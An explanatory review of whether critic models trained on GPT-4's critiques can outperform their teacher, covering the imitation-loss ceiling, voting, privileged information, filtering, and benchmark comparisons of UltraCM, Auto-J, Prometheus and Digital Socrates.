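# Can a critic model trained on a stronger model's critiques become better than that model?

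## What a critic model learns from its teacher, and why copying should stop there

A critic model is a language model that reads another model's answer to a question and writes down what is wrong with it. This critique normally includes a verdict (right or wrong) and often suggests revisions. Developers use critics to help people check long or technical work, and to help the model that wrote the answer (the generator) revise it. Both uses serve the larger aim of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to judge unaided.

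Open models of 2023 and 2024 were mostly poor critics, and their developers usually tried to improve them by imitation. They asked a stronger model (the teacher), typically OpenAI's GPT-4, for thousands of critiques and trained the weaker model (the student) to reproduce them. This is cheap because nobody has to pay experts to write critiques. But a student that learns only to write what its teacher would have written seems to have no way of becoming the better critic. This claim is the teacher ceiling. If it holds, imitation can spread a skill from the best model to the others but cannot improve the best model, which is the one people most need help supervising.

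### From a flawed answer to a training example

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems for *ProcessBench* and had human experts mark the first wrong step in each. One problem asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. A small open model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, correctly subtracts 360° to get cos 208°. It then claims that cos θ equals cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, and gets cos 28°. The correct answer is 152. A good critique should accept the steps before the false identity, identify the identity as the first error, explain why it is false (cos 30° is positive, but cos 150° is negative) and complete the solution to get 152.

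*Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a critic called SCRIT, represents a critique of a step-by-step solution as a triple c = (e, l, t). Here e is a comment on each step, l is the verdict and the number of the first wrong step (−1 if there is none), and t is a corrected solution. Critiques of essays or chat answers are looser, usually a list of flaws with their locations and suggested repairs.

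To build a dataset, developers gather questions and have several models of different strengths answer them, so that the mistakes vary. They mix in sound answers, because a student that meets only flawed ones learns to find fault with everything. The teacher then writes a critique of each answer. The student receives the question q and the answer a, and training adjusts its weights θ so that the teacher's critique c becomes more probable. This is supervised fine-tuning, and the quantity it minimises is

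L(θ) = −E[ log p_θ(c | q, a) ]

where p_θ is the probability the student assigns to the critique and E is an average over the dataset. A critique is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens, each given those before it. Every token counts alike, the polite opening phrase as much as the number of the faulty step. A student can therefore remove a good deal of its loss by picking up the teacher's manner. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) documented this in general chat models trained on ChatGPT's output: their answers became as fluent and confident as ChatGPT's while remaining less factual. Those were not critics, but they learned from example texts in the same way.

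### What "better" can mean

The simplest measure of a critic is verdict accuracy, the share of answers it correctly judges to be right or wrong. Measuring it requires only an answer key, but a correct verdict gets full credit even when the reasoning behind it is nonsense. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had people read critiques from CriticBench, an earlier benchmark that grades by verdict alone. The verdict was right in 81.3% of the critiques, but the readers judged nearly a third of those (26.0% of all critiques) to be of low quality.

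Error location asks for more. The critic must name the first wrong step of a flawed solution and must pass a sound one. Zheng and colleagues compute accuracy separately on the two kinds and take the harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × A_flawed × A_sound / (A_flawed + A_sound)

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of a critic's accuracy on sound and flawed solutions, so it is low when either accuracy is low. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small mathematics model, approved every sound solution in the grade-school part of ProcessBench but located the error in only 15.5% of the flawed ones. The ordinary average of those two figures is 58, while the F1 score is 26.8. Step-level marking also catches errors that an answer key cannot. Among solutions with a correct final answer, experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of the grade-school cases and 51.8% of the cases from Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad-level problems. Any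 training method that checks only the final answer will miss these errors, which are more common on harder problems.

The quality of a critique's text also has to be judged. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), in its instructions to annotators, defines a good critique as one that invents nothing, misses no error, and explains how to repair what it finds. No answer key can check this, so someone has to write a meta-critique, a critique of the critique that judges whether the faults it names are real and well described. In much of the early work, GPT-4 was both the teacher and the writer of the meta-critiques. A judge in that position would probably underrate a student that had surpassed it. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the key for grading other models.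 They found that each such judge underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked correct answers wrong on questions it had answered incorrectly.

Revision gain is the increase in the generator's accuracy after it uses the critiques to revise its answers. It comes closest to measuring what a critic is for, and it can disagree with the other measures. *Critique-RL* (2025) describes a half-trained critic that correctly spotted an error but gave such poor advice that the revised answer was also wrong. In *CriticEval* (2024), the open model InternLM2-20B-Chat revised its answers on tasks with checkable results, once using its own feedback and once using feedback written by people. The model's feedback scored 7.53 for quality and the human feedback scored 8.00, but the corrections scored 10.33 with the model's feedback and 50.50 with the human feedback. A related discrepancy appears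 when a judge model's verdicts are used as training rewards. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that answered true or false with judges that gave marks from 0 to 10. With the stronger of two judge models, training on marks produced the better model in seven of eight comparisons, although using marks made the judge's verdicts less accurate in every setting tested.

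Revision gain is also an imperfect measure because it depends on who does the revising. A critic that silently solves the problem from scratch and supplies the answer will also score well. RealCritic acknowledges this shortcut and uses prompts and a later check to discourage it.

Each of these scores applies only to the kind of problem tested. Every model in ProcessBench did worse as the problems got harder. GPT-4o fell from 79.2 on the grade-school problems to 53.5 on Omni-MATH, and one process reward model (a model that scores each step and writes nothing) fell from 70.8 to 21.0. So a student may become better than its teacher on the kind of problem it trained on and remain worse on everything else. A claim that the student is better therefore means little unless we know where the test questions came from.

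"GPT-4" in a results table usually means GPT-4 answering once, given only the question and the answer to critique. When GPT-4 wrote the training data, it often had more to work from: a reference solution, a list of marking criteria, or other models' critiques. A student can therefore outperform the teacher's single unaided attempt just by copying critiques the teacher wrote with help. That is a real gain, since the student then does in one unaided attempt what the teacher needed help to do. It is still a smaller achievement than outperforming the best critiques that could be obtained from the teacher with effort, and it is not always clear which of the two a published claim means.

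### The case for the ceiling

Researchers who hold that the ceiling exists tend to mention it only briefly, to justify a different approach. Tang and colleagues write in the SCRIT paper that the quality of critiques obtained from people or stronger models is "inherently bounded by the capabilities of the supervisors". Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) focus on errors in *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*, which introduced the MultiCritique dataset. GPT-4's critiques often describe a flaw wrongly or suggest a bad repair, and fine-tuning on them, they write, "propagates these flaws into the learned model". Neither paper derives the claim, though the derivation is short.

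Fix one question and one answer, and let p_T(c) be the probability that the teacher writes critique c about them. The student's average loss on this item splits into two parts:

−Σ p_T(c) log p_θ(c) = H(p_T) + KL(p_T ‖ p_θ)

The sum runs over all possible critiques. H(p_T) is the entropy of the teacher's distribution, which measures how much its critiques vary and doesn't depend on the student. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the loss is lowest when p_θ = p_T, meaning the student writes each critique exactly as often as the teacher does. The loss doesn't depend on whether a critique is true, so at this minimum the student also copies the teacher's errors. If the teacher gets this item wrong three times in ten, so does the student, and if the teacher makes the same mistake every time (a systematic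 error), the student does too. For any score r(c) given to a single critique, the student's expected score, Σ p_θ(c) r(c), therefore equals the teacher's at the minimum.

Having several teachers does not by itself help either. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, consider k experts who label the same kinds of input, with each input going to an expert picked at random. A learner that minimises cross-entropy (the loss above) ends up with the average of the experts' distributions. Its average score is therefore the average of the experts' scores, so at least one expert is always at least as good as the learner. This result, Proposition 1 in the paper, is the most general form of the ceiling.

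The proof assumes unlimited data, a student flexible enough to fit anything, and test items like the training items. With real students these assumptions mostly fail in ways that leave the student below its teacher, and nothing guarantees that it gets close. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) reports two limits in on-policy distillation, a method in which the student writes its own text and the teacher supplies a target for each token. The trained student never achieved in one attempt what the untrained student could already achieve in many, and smaller students stayed farther below the teacher. A better teacher usually helps. In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026), one round of correction raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 23.3% to 33.3% after training on the model's own critiques, and to 40.0% after training on critiques by the stronger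 DeepSeek-R1. The gap between the two results is only two problems out of thirty, so it is weak evidence. But *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that the strongest of four teachers taught a small student worst, apparently because its reasoning was too different from anything the student would write.

The argument is mathematically sound, but it applies to an actual critic only if four conditions hold, and developers can break them, sometimes without meaning to. The student must sample from the distribution it learned, without sharpening it. The teacher must write the training critiques in the same setup in which it is later tested. The dataset must contain every critique the teacher writes, good or bad, and nothing else. Training must continue until the student's distribution matches the teacher's.

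### When errors average out

Sampling is the easiest condition to break. A language model's temperature setting controls how it samples. At 1 the model samples from its learned distribution, and close to 0 it nearly always picks the most probable output. Zhang and colleagues show that sampling at low temperature amounts to a majority vote among the experts whose data the model learned from. They prove (Proposition 2) that a student beats its best expert at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if the student's most probable output does so on average. They give two cases where this happens. In the first (Proposition 3), a single expert is usually right and otherwise picks at random, so the right answer is its most common one. In the second (Proposition 4), several experts each know one part of the field and guess elsewhere. Their guesses are spread across the possible answers, so the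 expert who knows the right answer decides the vote.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained small transformer models on human games from the website Lichess, leaving out players above a chosen rating. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 played at about 1500. At temperature 1, they did not outperform the players they learned from. For the model trained on players up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched a chess engine's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%, and the benefit came mostly from a small number of positions where a blunder would have been costly. The model trained on players up to 1500 showed no comparable gain. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity, because the stronger group's moves varied less than those of weak players, who blunder in many different ways.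 They also caution that removing noise gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the reach of its experts.

Whether a student can improve on its teacher by learning from majority verdicts depends on the kind of errors the teacher makes. If the teacher gives the right verdict 70% of the time and its errors are independent from one attempt to the next, the majority of three attempts is right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or about 78%, and the majority of nine is right about 90% of the time. A student trained on the majority verdicts can reach those figures in a single attempt. If the teacher is instead always right on 70% of the items and always wrong on the other 30%, its accuracy is the same but voting adds nothing. On items where the teacher is usually but not always wrong, voting makes the verdicts worse, because the majority is wrong more often than a single attempt.

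| Number of votes | Right 70% of the time on every item | Always right on 70% of items, always wrong on the rest | Right 90% of the time on 60% of items, 40% on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 70% | 72% |
| 9 | 90% | 70% | 71% |
| Very many | 100% | 70% | 60% |

In the last column, a likely error eventually becomes certain as votes are added. The important figure is the share of items on which the teacher's most common verdict is right, which can't be determined from average accuracy.

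Real critics show both patterns. Zheng and colleagues ran open models on ProcessBench twice, once taking the single most probable answer and once taking the majority of eight samples. Averaged over the four parts of the test, the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview's score rose from 49.1 to 71.5 with voting. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct rose only slightly, from 58.5 to 61.2. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 36.8 to 32.6, and its accuracy on correct solutions to the grade-school problems halved, from 66.3% to 33.2%. Its samples often reported errors in correct solutions, and voting made these false reports more frequent.

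Models from different developers often make the same mistakes, which limits how much taking the votes from different models should help. On one leaderboard in the study by Kim and colleagues, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance, and the overlap was larger between more accurate models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 87% on legal questions. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3% there, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) finds signs of the same overlap among confident answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but on too few shared errors to establish much.

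A vote still leaves much of the group's knowledge unused. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two other ways for a student to draw on it. The researchers built simulated experts who write about invented facts, so they could control who knew what. Even if non-experts share a misconception, a student can beat every individual expert provided each expert writes mostly about what it knows, because most of the data on each subject is then correct. For a critique dataset, this would mean sending program code to the teacher that is best at code instead of asking every teacher about everything. The student can also combine facts that no single expert held together, though the results here were modest. On questions that required joining two experts' knowledge, the student scored 34%, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts, and it passed 60% only when it wrote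 out the intermediate step.

The chess result doesn't carry over directly to critics, because a chess move is a few characters long and a critique may run to hundreds of tokens. Choosing the most likely next token at each point in a critique is therefore not the same as voting on verdicts. A closer equivalent is to sample several critiques, take the majority verdict and train only on the critiques that agree with it. The teacher can also vote, which limits the student's advantage. A student that learns from majorities of nine answers outperforms a single answer from the teacher but at best matches the teacher's own majority of nine, though it uses only a ninth of the compute.

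### Help, filters and outside labels

Developers can give the teacher a reference solution s when it writes the training critiques, then remove s from the student's input. The student then learns to imitate p_T(c | q, a, s) instead of p_T(c | q, a), so its ceiling rises to the teacher's performance with the solution. SCRIT relies on this method.

Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, measured the value of privileged information for training agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps. Their teacher, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, saw the correct actions and the grading criteria while it reviewed the steps of smaller models, and it wrote critiques and corrected actions for them to learn from. In simulated customer service, taking this information away from the teacher lowered the students' task success by 7.5 points on average. In WebShop, a simulated online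 store, the smallest Gemma student learned to buy the right item in 65.3% of cases, compared with 53.1% for the 31B model working unaided. The 31B model also improved, to 61.0%, when it learned from critiques it had written of its own attempts. These figures measure success at the task and not skill in criticism, but a critic can surpass its teacher in the same way. The method is limited, because if the reference solution contains something that nobody could work out from the question and the answer, the student can only learn to guess at it.

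Filtering the teacher's critiques also changes what the student learns to copy. Say that 40% of the critiques are good, and that some test, such as whether the revised answer matches the key, passes 95% of the good ones and 10% of the bad. Out of 1,000 critiques, 380 good and 60 bad ones remain, so about 86% of the remainder is good. A student that copied the remainder perfectly would write good critiques far more often than the teacher, even though it had learned only to imitate. The teacher wrote every critique in the training data, and the new information comes from selecting among them. The improvement depends heavily on how many bad critiques pass. If the test passed 40% of them instead of 10%, the good share would drop to 61%.

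The calculation treats all items as one pool, which makes the method look better than it is. If the teacher never writes a good critique of an item, the filter either drops the item or lets a bad critique into the dataset. Filtering therefore helps most with the teacher's occasional errors and does little about its systematic ones. It also skews the training data towards easier problems.

Labels that don't come from the teacher can correct those systematic errors. On ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 19.9 when Zheng and colleagues prompted it to act as a critic. After they fine-tuned it on PRM800K, a public collection of human judgements on individual solution steps, it scored 56.5. That was higher than a prompted model of the same family with ten times the parameters (45.5) and not far below GPT-4o (61.9). The fine-tuned model marks steps without explaining its marks, so it is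 only partly a critic. But no stronger model taught it where errors lie, so any limit its training labels impose comes from the human judgements. Reinforcement learning can go further because it needs no example critiques. The model trains on its own outputs, and those that earn a higher reward become more likely. The reward may be a verifiable outcome, one that can be checked without a model's opinion, such as a passed unit test or a matching final answer. If the reward is another model's opinion, the critic is again limited by a model's ability, this time the judge's.

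### What the student already knew

The derivation describes where training ends, but the student may be better than its teacher along the way because it starts with strengths of its own. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Teacher*, observed this in on-policy distillation on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks carried out in text. A small Gemma model started with a success rate of 16.5%, compared with its teacher's 68.9%. Its success rate rose to 82.8%, then fell to 73.7% as training continued. Nine of eleven training runs showed the same rise and fall.

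Their explanation starts from the gradient of the loss, which for each possible token is the student's probability minus the teacher's. Training therefore pushes down any token the student favours more than the teacher does, even if that token led to success. Early on, training improves the student's weak decisions faster than it worsens its good ones. In a toy model, a task needs two correct decisions, and the teacher gets each right with probability 0.83, so it succeeds 68.9% of the time. The student starts at 0.99 on one decision and 0.10 on the other, for a success rate of 9.9%. If the weak decision improves much faster than the strong one decays, the student's success rate rises to 82.0% and then drifts down to the teacher's 68.9%. The imitation loss falls the whole time, so it doesn't reveal that the student was better partway through training.

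The benefit also seems to depend less on the teacher being right than the ceiling argument suggests. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) trained students only on mathematics problems that the teacher had failed to solve. When the teacher had been through additional reinforcement learning, these students improved as much as students trained on problems it had solved, or slightly more. When teacher and student came from the same training recipe, the student gained little even from problems the teacher had solved every time. A critique can also help a model that knows more than the critic. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the critique need not contain the solution if it points the stronger model towards knowledge it already has. Some variants of distillation change the objective. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) extrapolates past the teacher instead of matching it, and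 its student overtook the specialised teachers it had learned from, although those teachers owed their advantage to reinforcement learning.

None of these experiments trained a critic, so it is a conjecture that critics overshoot in the same way. But the mechanism should carry over, so a student that already notices some kind of mistake its teacher overlooks should keep that ability for a while and lose it if the copying goes on. To prevent such losses, Zhong and colleagues switched off the teacher's signal wherever the student had disagreed with the teacher and succeeded. Their students then finished up to 20 points above their teachers. This method requires knowing which attempts succeeded, which the simulator provides in household tasks. A critic would need a source other than the teacher to determine which of its verdicts were right.

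## Critics copied from GPT-4: UltraCM, Auto-J, Prometheus and Digital Socrates

Shepherd, an open critic that Wang, Yu and colleagues introduced in August 2023, learned from feedback posted in online communities and critiques written by human annotators, not from a stronger model. Human critiques are scarce and expensive. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) lists only 1,317 of them for Shepherd, and Lan and colleagues put the price of one at about $8. At that price, the 255,864 critiques in the UltraFeedback dataset would have cost about $2 million. Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 write them instead and trained a critic called UltraCM on them.

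Auto-J, Prometheus and Digital Socrates appeared at about the same time and learned from the same teacher, GPT-4. All four students, including UltraCM, were versions of Llama 2, Meta's open model of 2023, with 7 or 13 billion parameters. If the ceiling argument holds, they should at best have equalled GPT-4, unless their training or tests involved something besides imitation. Yet for three of the four, the developers reported at least one result in which the student matched or beat GPT-4.

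### Four ways of getting critiques from GPT-4

UltraCM's training method is the closest to plain imitation. Cui and colleagues gathered 63,967 instructions and had four models, drawn from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 assessed each answer and suggested improvements. They then trained UltraCM, a 13B model, on all 255,864 critiques, good and bad.

Auto-J learned from far fewer critiques, about 4,400, but its developers gave GPT-4 much more help. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, sorted user requests into 58 scenarios, such as planning or writing an email, and wrote 332 criteria for judging the answers. In 3,436 of the training examples, GPT-4 used the scenario's criteria to decide which of two answers was better and gave reasons. People had already marked which answer they preferred, and Li and colleagues threw out every judgement that contradicted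 the human preference. In the other 960, GPT-4 critiqued a single answer twice, once with the criteria and once without, and then merged the two critiques. Li and colleagues left the criteria out of the 13B student's input because early versions that received them tended to paraphrase them instead of applying them.

In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write almost all the training data for the critic of the same name, including the flawed answers. They started with 50 scoring rubrics of their own, each naming a quality to judge and describing what deserves each mark from 1 to 5. GPT-4 expanded these to 1,000 rubrics and wrote 20 instructions for each. For every instruction, it wrote five answers, one for each mark and written to fit that mark. It also wrote feedback explaining the mark for each answer, which came to 100,000 pieces of feedback. Finally, it wrote a separate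 answer to each instruction, worth a 5, as a reference. Prometheus receives the reference answer and the rubric during training, and needs both at test time too.

Digital Socrates has a narrower job. It is given a multiple-choice question on science or common sense, along with the correct option, and critiques the explanation a model gives for its choice. Gu, Tafjord and Clark (2023) defined a critique as five items: the main flaw stated as a sentence, its type (one of eight, such as incorrect information or an answer that contradicts the reasoning), general advice, specific advice, and a score from 0 to 5. GPT-4 wrote the first drafts. Crowdworkers rated some of them from 0 to 3, and two of the three researchers rewrote bad ones. Rated critiques went into the training set only if they scored 2 or 3. The final set held about 3,900 critiques, roughly half of them unrated.

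Only UltraCM meets the conditions of the ceiling argument reasonably well. GPT-4 had help writing the critiques for Auto-J, and the training data for both Auto-J and Digital Socrates was filtered using human judgement.

### Results against the teacher

| Critic | Student's size | Where the student was level or ahead | Where GPT-4 was ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraCM | 13B | Not compared | Not compared |
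| Auto-J | 13B | Judges preferred its critiques to GPT-4's | Agreement with people on the better of two answers: 62.3% against 55.0% |
| Prometheus | 7B, 13B | Correlation with human marks: 0.897 against 0.882 | Agreement with human preferences, no reference answer given: 88.7% against 79.2% |
| Digital Socrates | 7B, 13B | Type of flaw matches people's view: 84% against 81% | Critiques that people rated good: 92% against 82% |

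GPT-4 scored UltraCM's critiques on a scale of 1 to 7, using 50 questions from each of nine datasets, and they averaged 5.92. Critiques from GPT-3.5, OpenAI's cheaper model at the time, averaged 6.17, and those from Llama-2-13B-Chat, which was built on the same base model as UltraCM, averaged 5.03. GPT-4 was not tested as a critic. Shepherd averaged 3.23, but Cui and colleagues tested a copy that volunteers had trained on Shepherd's data, because Wang and colleagues had not released their model. That score is therefore weak evidence about whether people or GPT-4 make better teachers.

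Li and colleagues made a stronger claim for Auto-J. They had GPT-4 and four graduate students compare critiques of 232 answers in pairs, and both kinds of judge rated Auto-J's critiques above those of every other model in the test, including GPT-4. But GPT-4 was better at choosing the better of two answers. Each model judged every pair twice, once in each order, and was counted right only if both verdicts matched the human label. GPT-4 beat Auto-J by seven points over 1,392 pairs and lost to it in only one of eight groups of scenarios, general communication. *Reformatted Alignment* (2024) describes Auto-J as the best critique model besides GPT-4.

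The best-known claim that a critic matched GPT-4 comes from Prometheus. Kim and colleagues had people score 45 answers, each under its own rubric, and computed the Pearson correlation between their scores and each model's (1 is a perfect linear match). The correlation was 0.897 for the 13B Prometheus, 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5. With 45 items, the 95% confidence interval around 0.897 runs from roughly 0.82 to 0.94, so the lead over GPT-4 could easily be chance. The people also preferred Prometheus's feedback to GPT-4's 58.62% of the time. They rejected GPT-4's mostly for being general or abstract, and Prometheus's mostly for being too harsh. The sample contained no coding or mathematics questions, on which Kim and colleagues say GPT-4 would have been hard to beat.

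Digital Socrates offers the most informative comparison because three people judged each critique on more than one criterion. On the same 270 questions, they rated 92% of GPT-4's critiques good, compared with 82% of the 13B student's and 75% of the 7B student's. The ten-point gap between GPT-4 and the 13B student is too large to put down to chance. But people agreed with both students slightly more often than with GPT-4 about the type of flaw, and the students' scores for the explanations were as close to the human scores as GPT-4's were. The three-point lead on the type of flaw could be due to chance, though Gu and colleagues suggest that the human ratings in the training data may have helped. The students learned less well how to state the flaw and what to advise.

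### One test for all of them

Each team chose its own test for its critic. Lan and colleagues later ran all the critics except Digital Socrates on the same two tests, CriticEval and CriticBench. In CriticEval, GPT-4 marks the text of a critique out of 10, using a human critique for reference. CriticBench grades only the verdicts and reports an F1 score.

| Model | Critique text, out of 10 | Revised answers, out of 10 | Verdicts on CriticBench |
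|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 7.90 | 7.71 | 78.75 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 5.06 | 6.20 | 51.44 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 5.04 | 5.98 | 70.71 |
| Auto-J-13B | 4.21 | 5.62 | 67.41 |
| UltraCM-13B | 4.12 | 4.85 | 59.39 |
| Prometheus-7B, re-trained | 2.54 | 4.57 | 54.25 |

None of the three students comes close to GPT-4. All three also score worse in every column than Llama3-8B-Instruct, a general chat model not trained specifically as a critic. Llama 3 is a generation newer than the Llama 2 models behind UltraCM and Auto-J, and a better base model may help more than training on a quarter of a million critiques, so these scores don't show that learning from GPT-4 made the students worse.

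Lan and colleagues also trained one base model, InternLM2-7B, separately on each team's data, which removes that difference. Before training, it scored 3.73 out of 10 for its written critiques and 24.71 for its verdicts. These scores changed to 3.56 and 67.76 with Auto-J's data, 4.42 and 58.67 with UltraFeedback's, and 2.54 and 49.76 with Prometheus's. Training on GPT-4's critiques at least doubled the verdict score in every case, but the written critiques improved a little in one case and got worse in two. Part of the rise in verdict scores is probably superficial, since the original model may have been giving one of the two verdicts far too often. Even so, these results resemble those in Digital Socrates, where the students matched their teacher at classifying flaws but were worse at writing about them.

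Lan and colleagues were promoting a rival dataset, so their treatment of the older critics needs checking. Their test of Prometheus is the least fair. Neither benchmark supplies the rubric and reference answer that Prometheus expects, so they trained a new model on the Prometheus data and had it write both. Its low score shows that this altered model is a poor critic, but is much weaker evidence about the original model used as intended. They also report two different CriticBench scores for it, 54.25 and 49.76. The scores for critique text may be biased too, because GPT-4 graded GPT-4-Turbo and may favor its own style. But that preference would have to be very strong to explain a gap of more than three and a half points, and GPT-4 also came first on the verdicts, which no model graded.

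### Where the parity came from

Much of Prometheus's strength comes from the rubric and reference answer it is given. Kim and colleagues trained versions of the 7B model that each lacked one input and tested them on Feedback Bench, which they had built in the same way as the training data. On rubrics the model had not seen, the full version's marks correlated at 0.847 with the intended ones. The correlation fell to 0.745 without the rubric and 0.626 without the reference answer. GPT-4 scored 0.743 on the same items, so removing the reference answer alone took Prometheus from above GPT-4 to well below it. Kim and colleagues explain that a critic with a good answer can compare the response with it and doesn't have to solve the task. GPT-4 usually supplied that answer in their tests, so Prometheus still depended on GPT-4 after training.

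The wins on Feedback Bench have a second cause. The correct mark there is the one GPT-4 was aiming for when it wrote the answer. When GPT-4 later marks the answer, it has to infer that target from the text without being given it. Prometheus was trained on 100,000 examples of answers GPT-4 wrote to deserve a particular mark, such as a 2 or a 4, so it can learn to recognise them. Kim and colleagues call it natural that a model trained on such data should win. Lan and colleagues object that the five answers stay very close to GPT-4's reference answer, whereas real answers go wrong in more varied ways.

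The advantage disappears on other people's questions. Kim and colleagues tested Prometheus, without a reference answer, on HHH Alignment, a set of 221 pairs of answers for which people had chosen the more helpful, honest or harmless one. The 13B version agreed with people on 79.2% of the pairs and GPT-4 on 88.7%. The figures were 57.7% and 63.9% on a second set of human preferences. Prometheus scored about five points higher than the Llama 2 model it started from on both sets, so some of its training carried over to these questions, but not enough to match GPT-4.

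Auto-J won the comparison of critiques for a different reason. It was trained on critiques that GPT-4 wrote with more help than it had in the test. GPT-4 produced each training critique by merging two drafts, one of them written with a list of criteria. In the test, Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same short prompt as Auto-J, with no criteria and only one attempt. We therefore don't know whether Auto-J would also have beaten GPT-4 with the criteria and the second draft.

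Another possibility is that the judges were rewarding appearance. Li and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 almost never declared a tie between two critiques, while people sometimes did so in more than 30% of cases. They suspect that Auto-J's clear structure led GPT-4 to pay less attention to the content. One critique they present as a success gives this some support. A user asks how to grill salmon, and the answer recommends medium-high heat, five to seven minutes on the skin side until the fish flakes easily with a fork, and three or four minutes more after turning. Auto-J's critique is long and orderly. It lists the absence of cooking times as a main shortcoming, then quotes the cooking times and calls them vague. It also objects that the answer doesn't explain how to tell when the fish is done, although the answer includes the fork test. A reader who compares two critiques without going back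 to the recipe could easily prefer this one.

GPT-4 was commonly used as the grader. A survey of earlier test sets in *CriticEval* lists it as the judge of critique text for Shepherd, Auto-J and UltraFeedback. GPT-4 may favor a student that has picked up its manner, which would raise UltraCM's scores relative to Llama 2 models that had not been trained on GPT-4's critiques. But it may also underrate a student that has surpassed it. Cui and colleagues found a similar error when GPT-4 was judging answers instead of critiques. On reasoning questions, it gave their chat model more losses than human judges did. They had an expert work out the true answers, and the resulting tally was close to the human one, so GPT-4 had probably been underrating the model.

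Some tests treat GPT-4's mark as the correct one. Kim and colleagues used three public sets of questions this way. Prometheus's correlation with GPT-4 was about 0.47 on each, while GPT-4's correlation with itself on a second run was between 0.84 and 0.95. Such a test counts every disagreement with GPT-4 as an error, even when the critic is right, so it can't show that a critic is better than GPT-4. Averaging can also make a critic look more similar to GPT-4 than it is. Auto-J's ranking of 53 chat models had a correlation of 0.97 with GPT-4's ranking, but its marks for individual answers had a correlation of only 0.57 with GPT-4's.

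### Outside the training format

If these critics did well because the test conditions were familiar, they should do badly when the conditions change. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, using Auto-J, Prometheus and two similar models, JudgeLM (which learned from GPT-4) and PandaLM (which learned from GPT-3.5). They ran each model on the others' tests as well as its own. They assessed only the verdicts and marks, not the written critiques.

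The critics did well on their own tests but much worse on others. JudgeLM chose correctly between two answers in 82.4% of cases in its own test, against 84.2% for GPT-4, and Prometheus was clearly ahead of GPT-4 on its own test. But Prometheus was trained to score one answer at a time, and when it had to choose between two in JudgeLM's test, it was right in 24.6% of cases. When Huang and colleagues had it score the two answers separately and compared the scores, it reached 54.2%, still 30 points behind GPT-4. None of the four critics was trained on multi-turn conversations, and on a test made of these they scored between 48.7% and 55.2%, against 66.9% for GPT-4.

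The students did worst on LLMBar, which tests whether a judge can recognize the better answer even when another is more polished. Four of its parts pair a correct answer with a wrong one that reads better, for example because it is more fluent or longer. Random guessing would score 50%. All four students scored below that on all four parts, and most of their sixteen scores were below 30%, while GPT-4 scored between 64% and 77%. The students consistently preferred the better-looking answer, as one would expect if they had learned the style of good criticism more thoroughly than its substance.

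These critics had also become less responsive to instructions. When Huang and colleagues asked JudgeLM and PandaLM to explain their reasons before giving a verdict, both kept answering in their old format, though the same request helped GPT-3.5. They also asked Auto-J to judge factual accuracy in particular, and its results were about the same as with its ordinary prompt. Someone using a critic to check for one specific danger would need it to follow such an instruction.

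Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had turned these models into classifiers for one task. As evidence, they trained DeBERTa on the same data to output only the verdict or the mark. DeBERTa is an older kind of language model that cannot write text and is 20 times smaller than a 7B model. On three of the four home tests, it came close to the released critics or did slightly better. The exception was Auto-J's test, where many items were probably too long for it. On Prometheus's test, the marks from DeBERTa and two newly trained 7B models correlated at 0.95 or more with one another but at about 0.63 with GPT-4's. The three models had learned nearly the same way of judging from the data, and it differed from GPT-4's.

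The conclusion is a little too strong. Huang and colleagues compare the students with OpenAI's models and not with the Llama models they were built from, so some of the failures on LLMBar may predate the critic training. How much training narrows a model also seems to depend on how varied the data is. Kim and colleagues trained a second critic from the same 13B base model as Prometheus, also on GPT-4's feedback. Its training data covered only 12 broad rubrics, taken from an existing test called FLASK, while Prometheus's covered 1,000. The second critic followed GPT-4's marks on FLASK more closely than Prometheus did, but its score on the human preferences in HHH Alignment fell from 73.8% before training to 67.4%, while Prometheus's rose to 79.2%.

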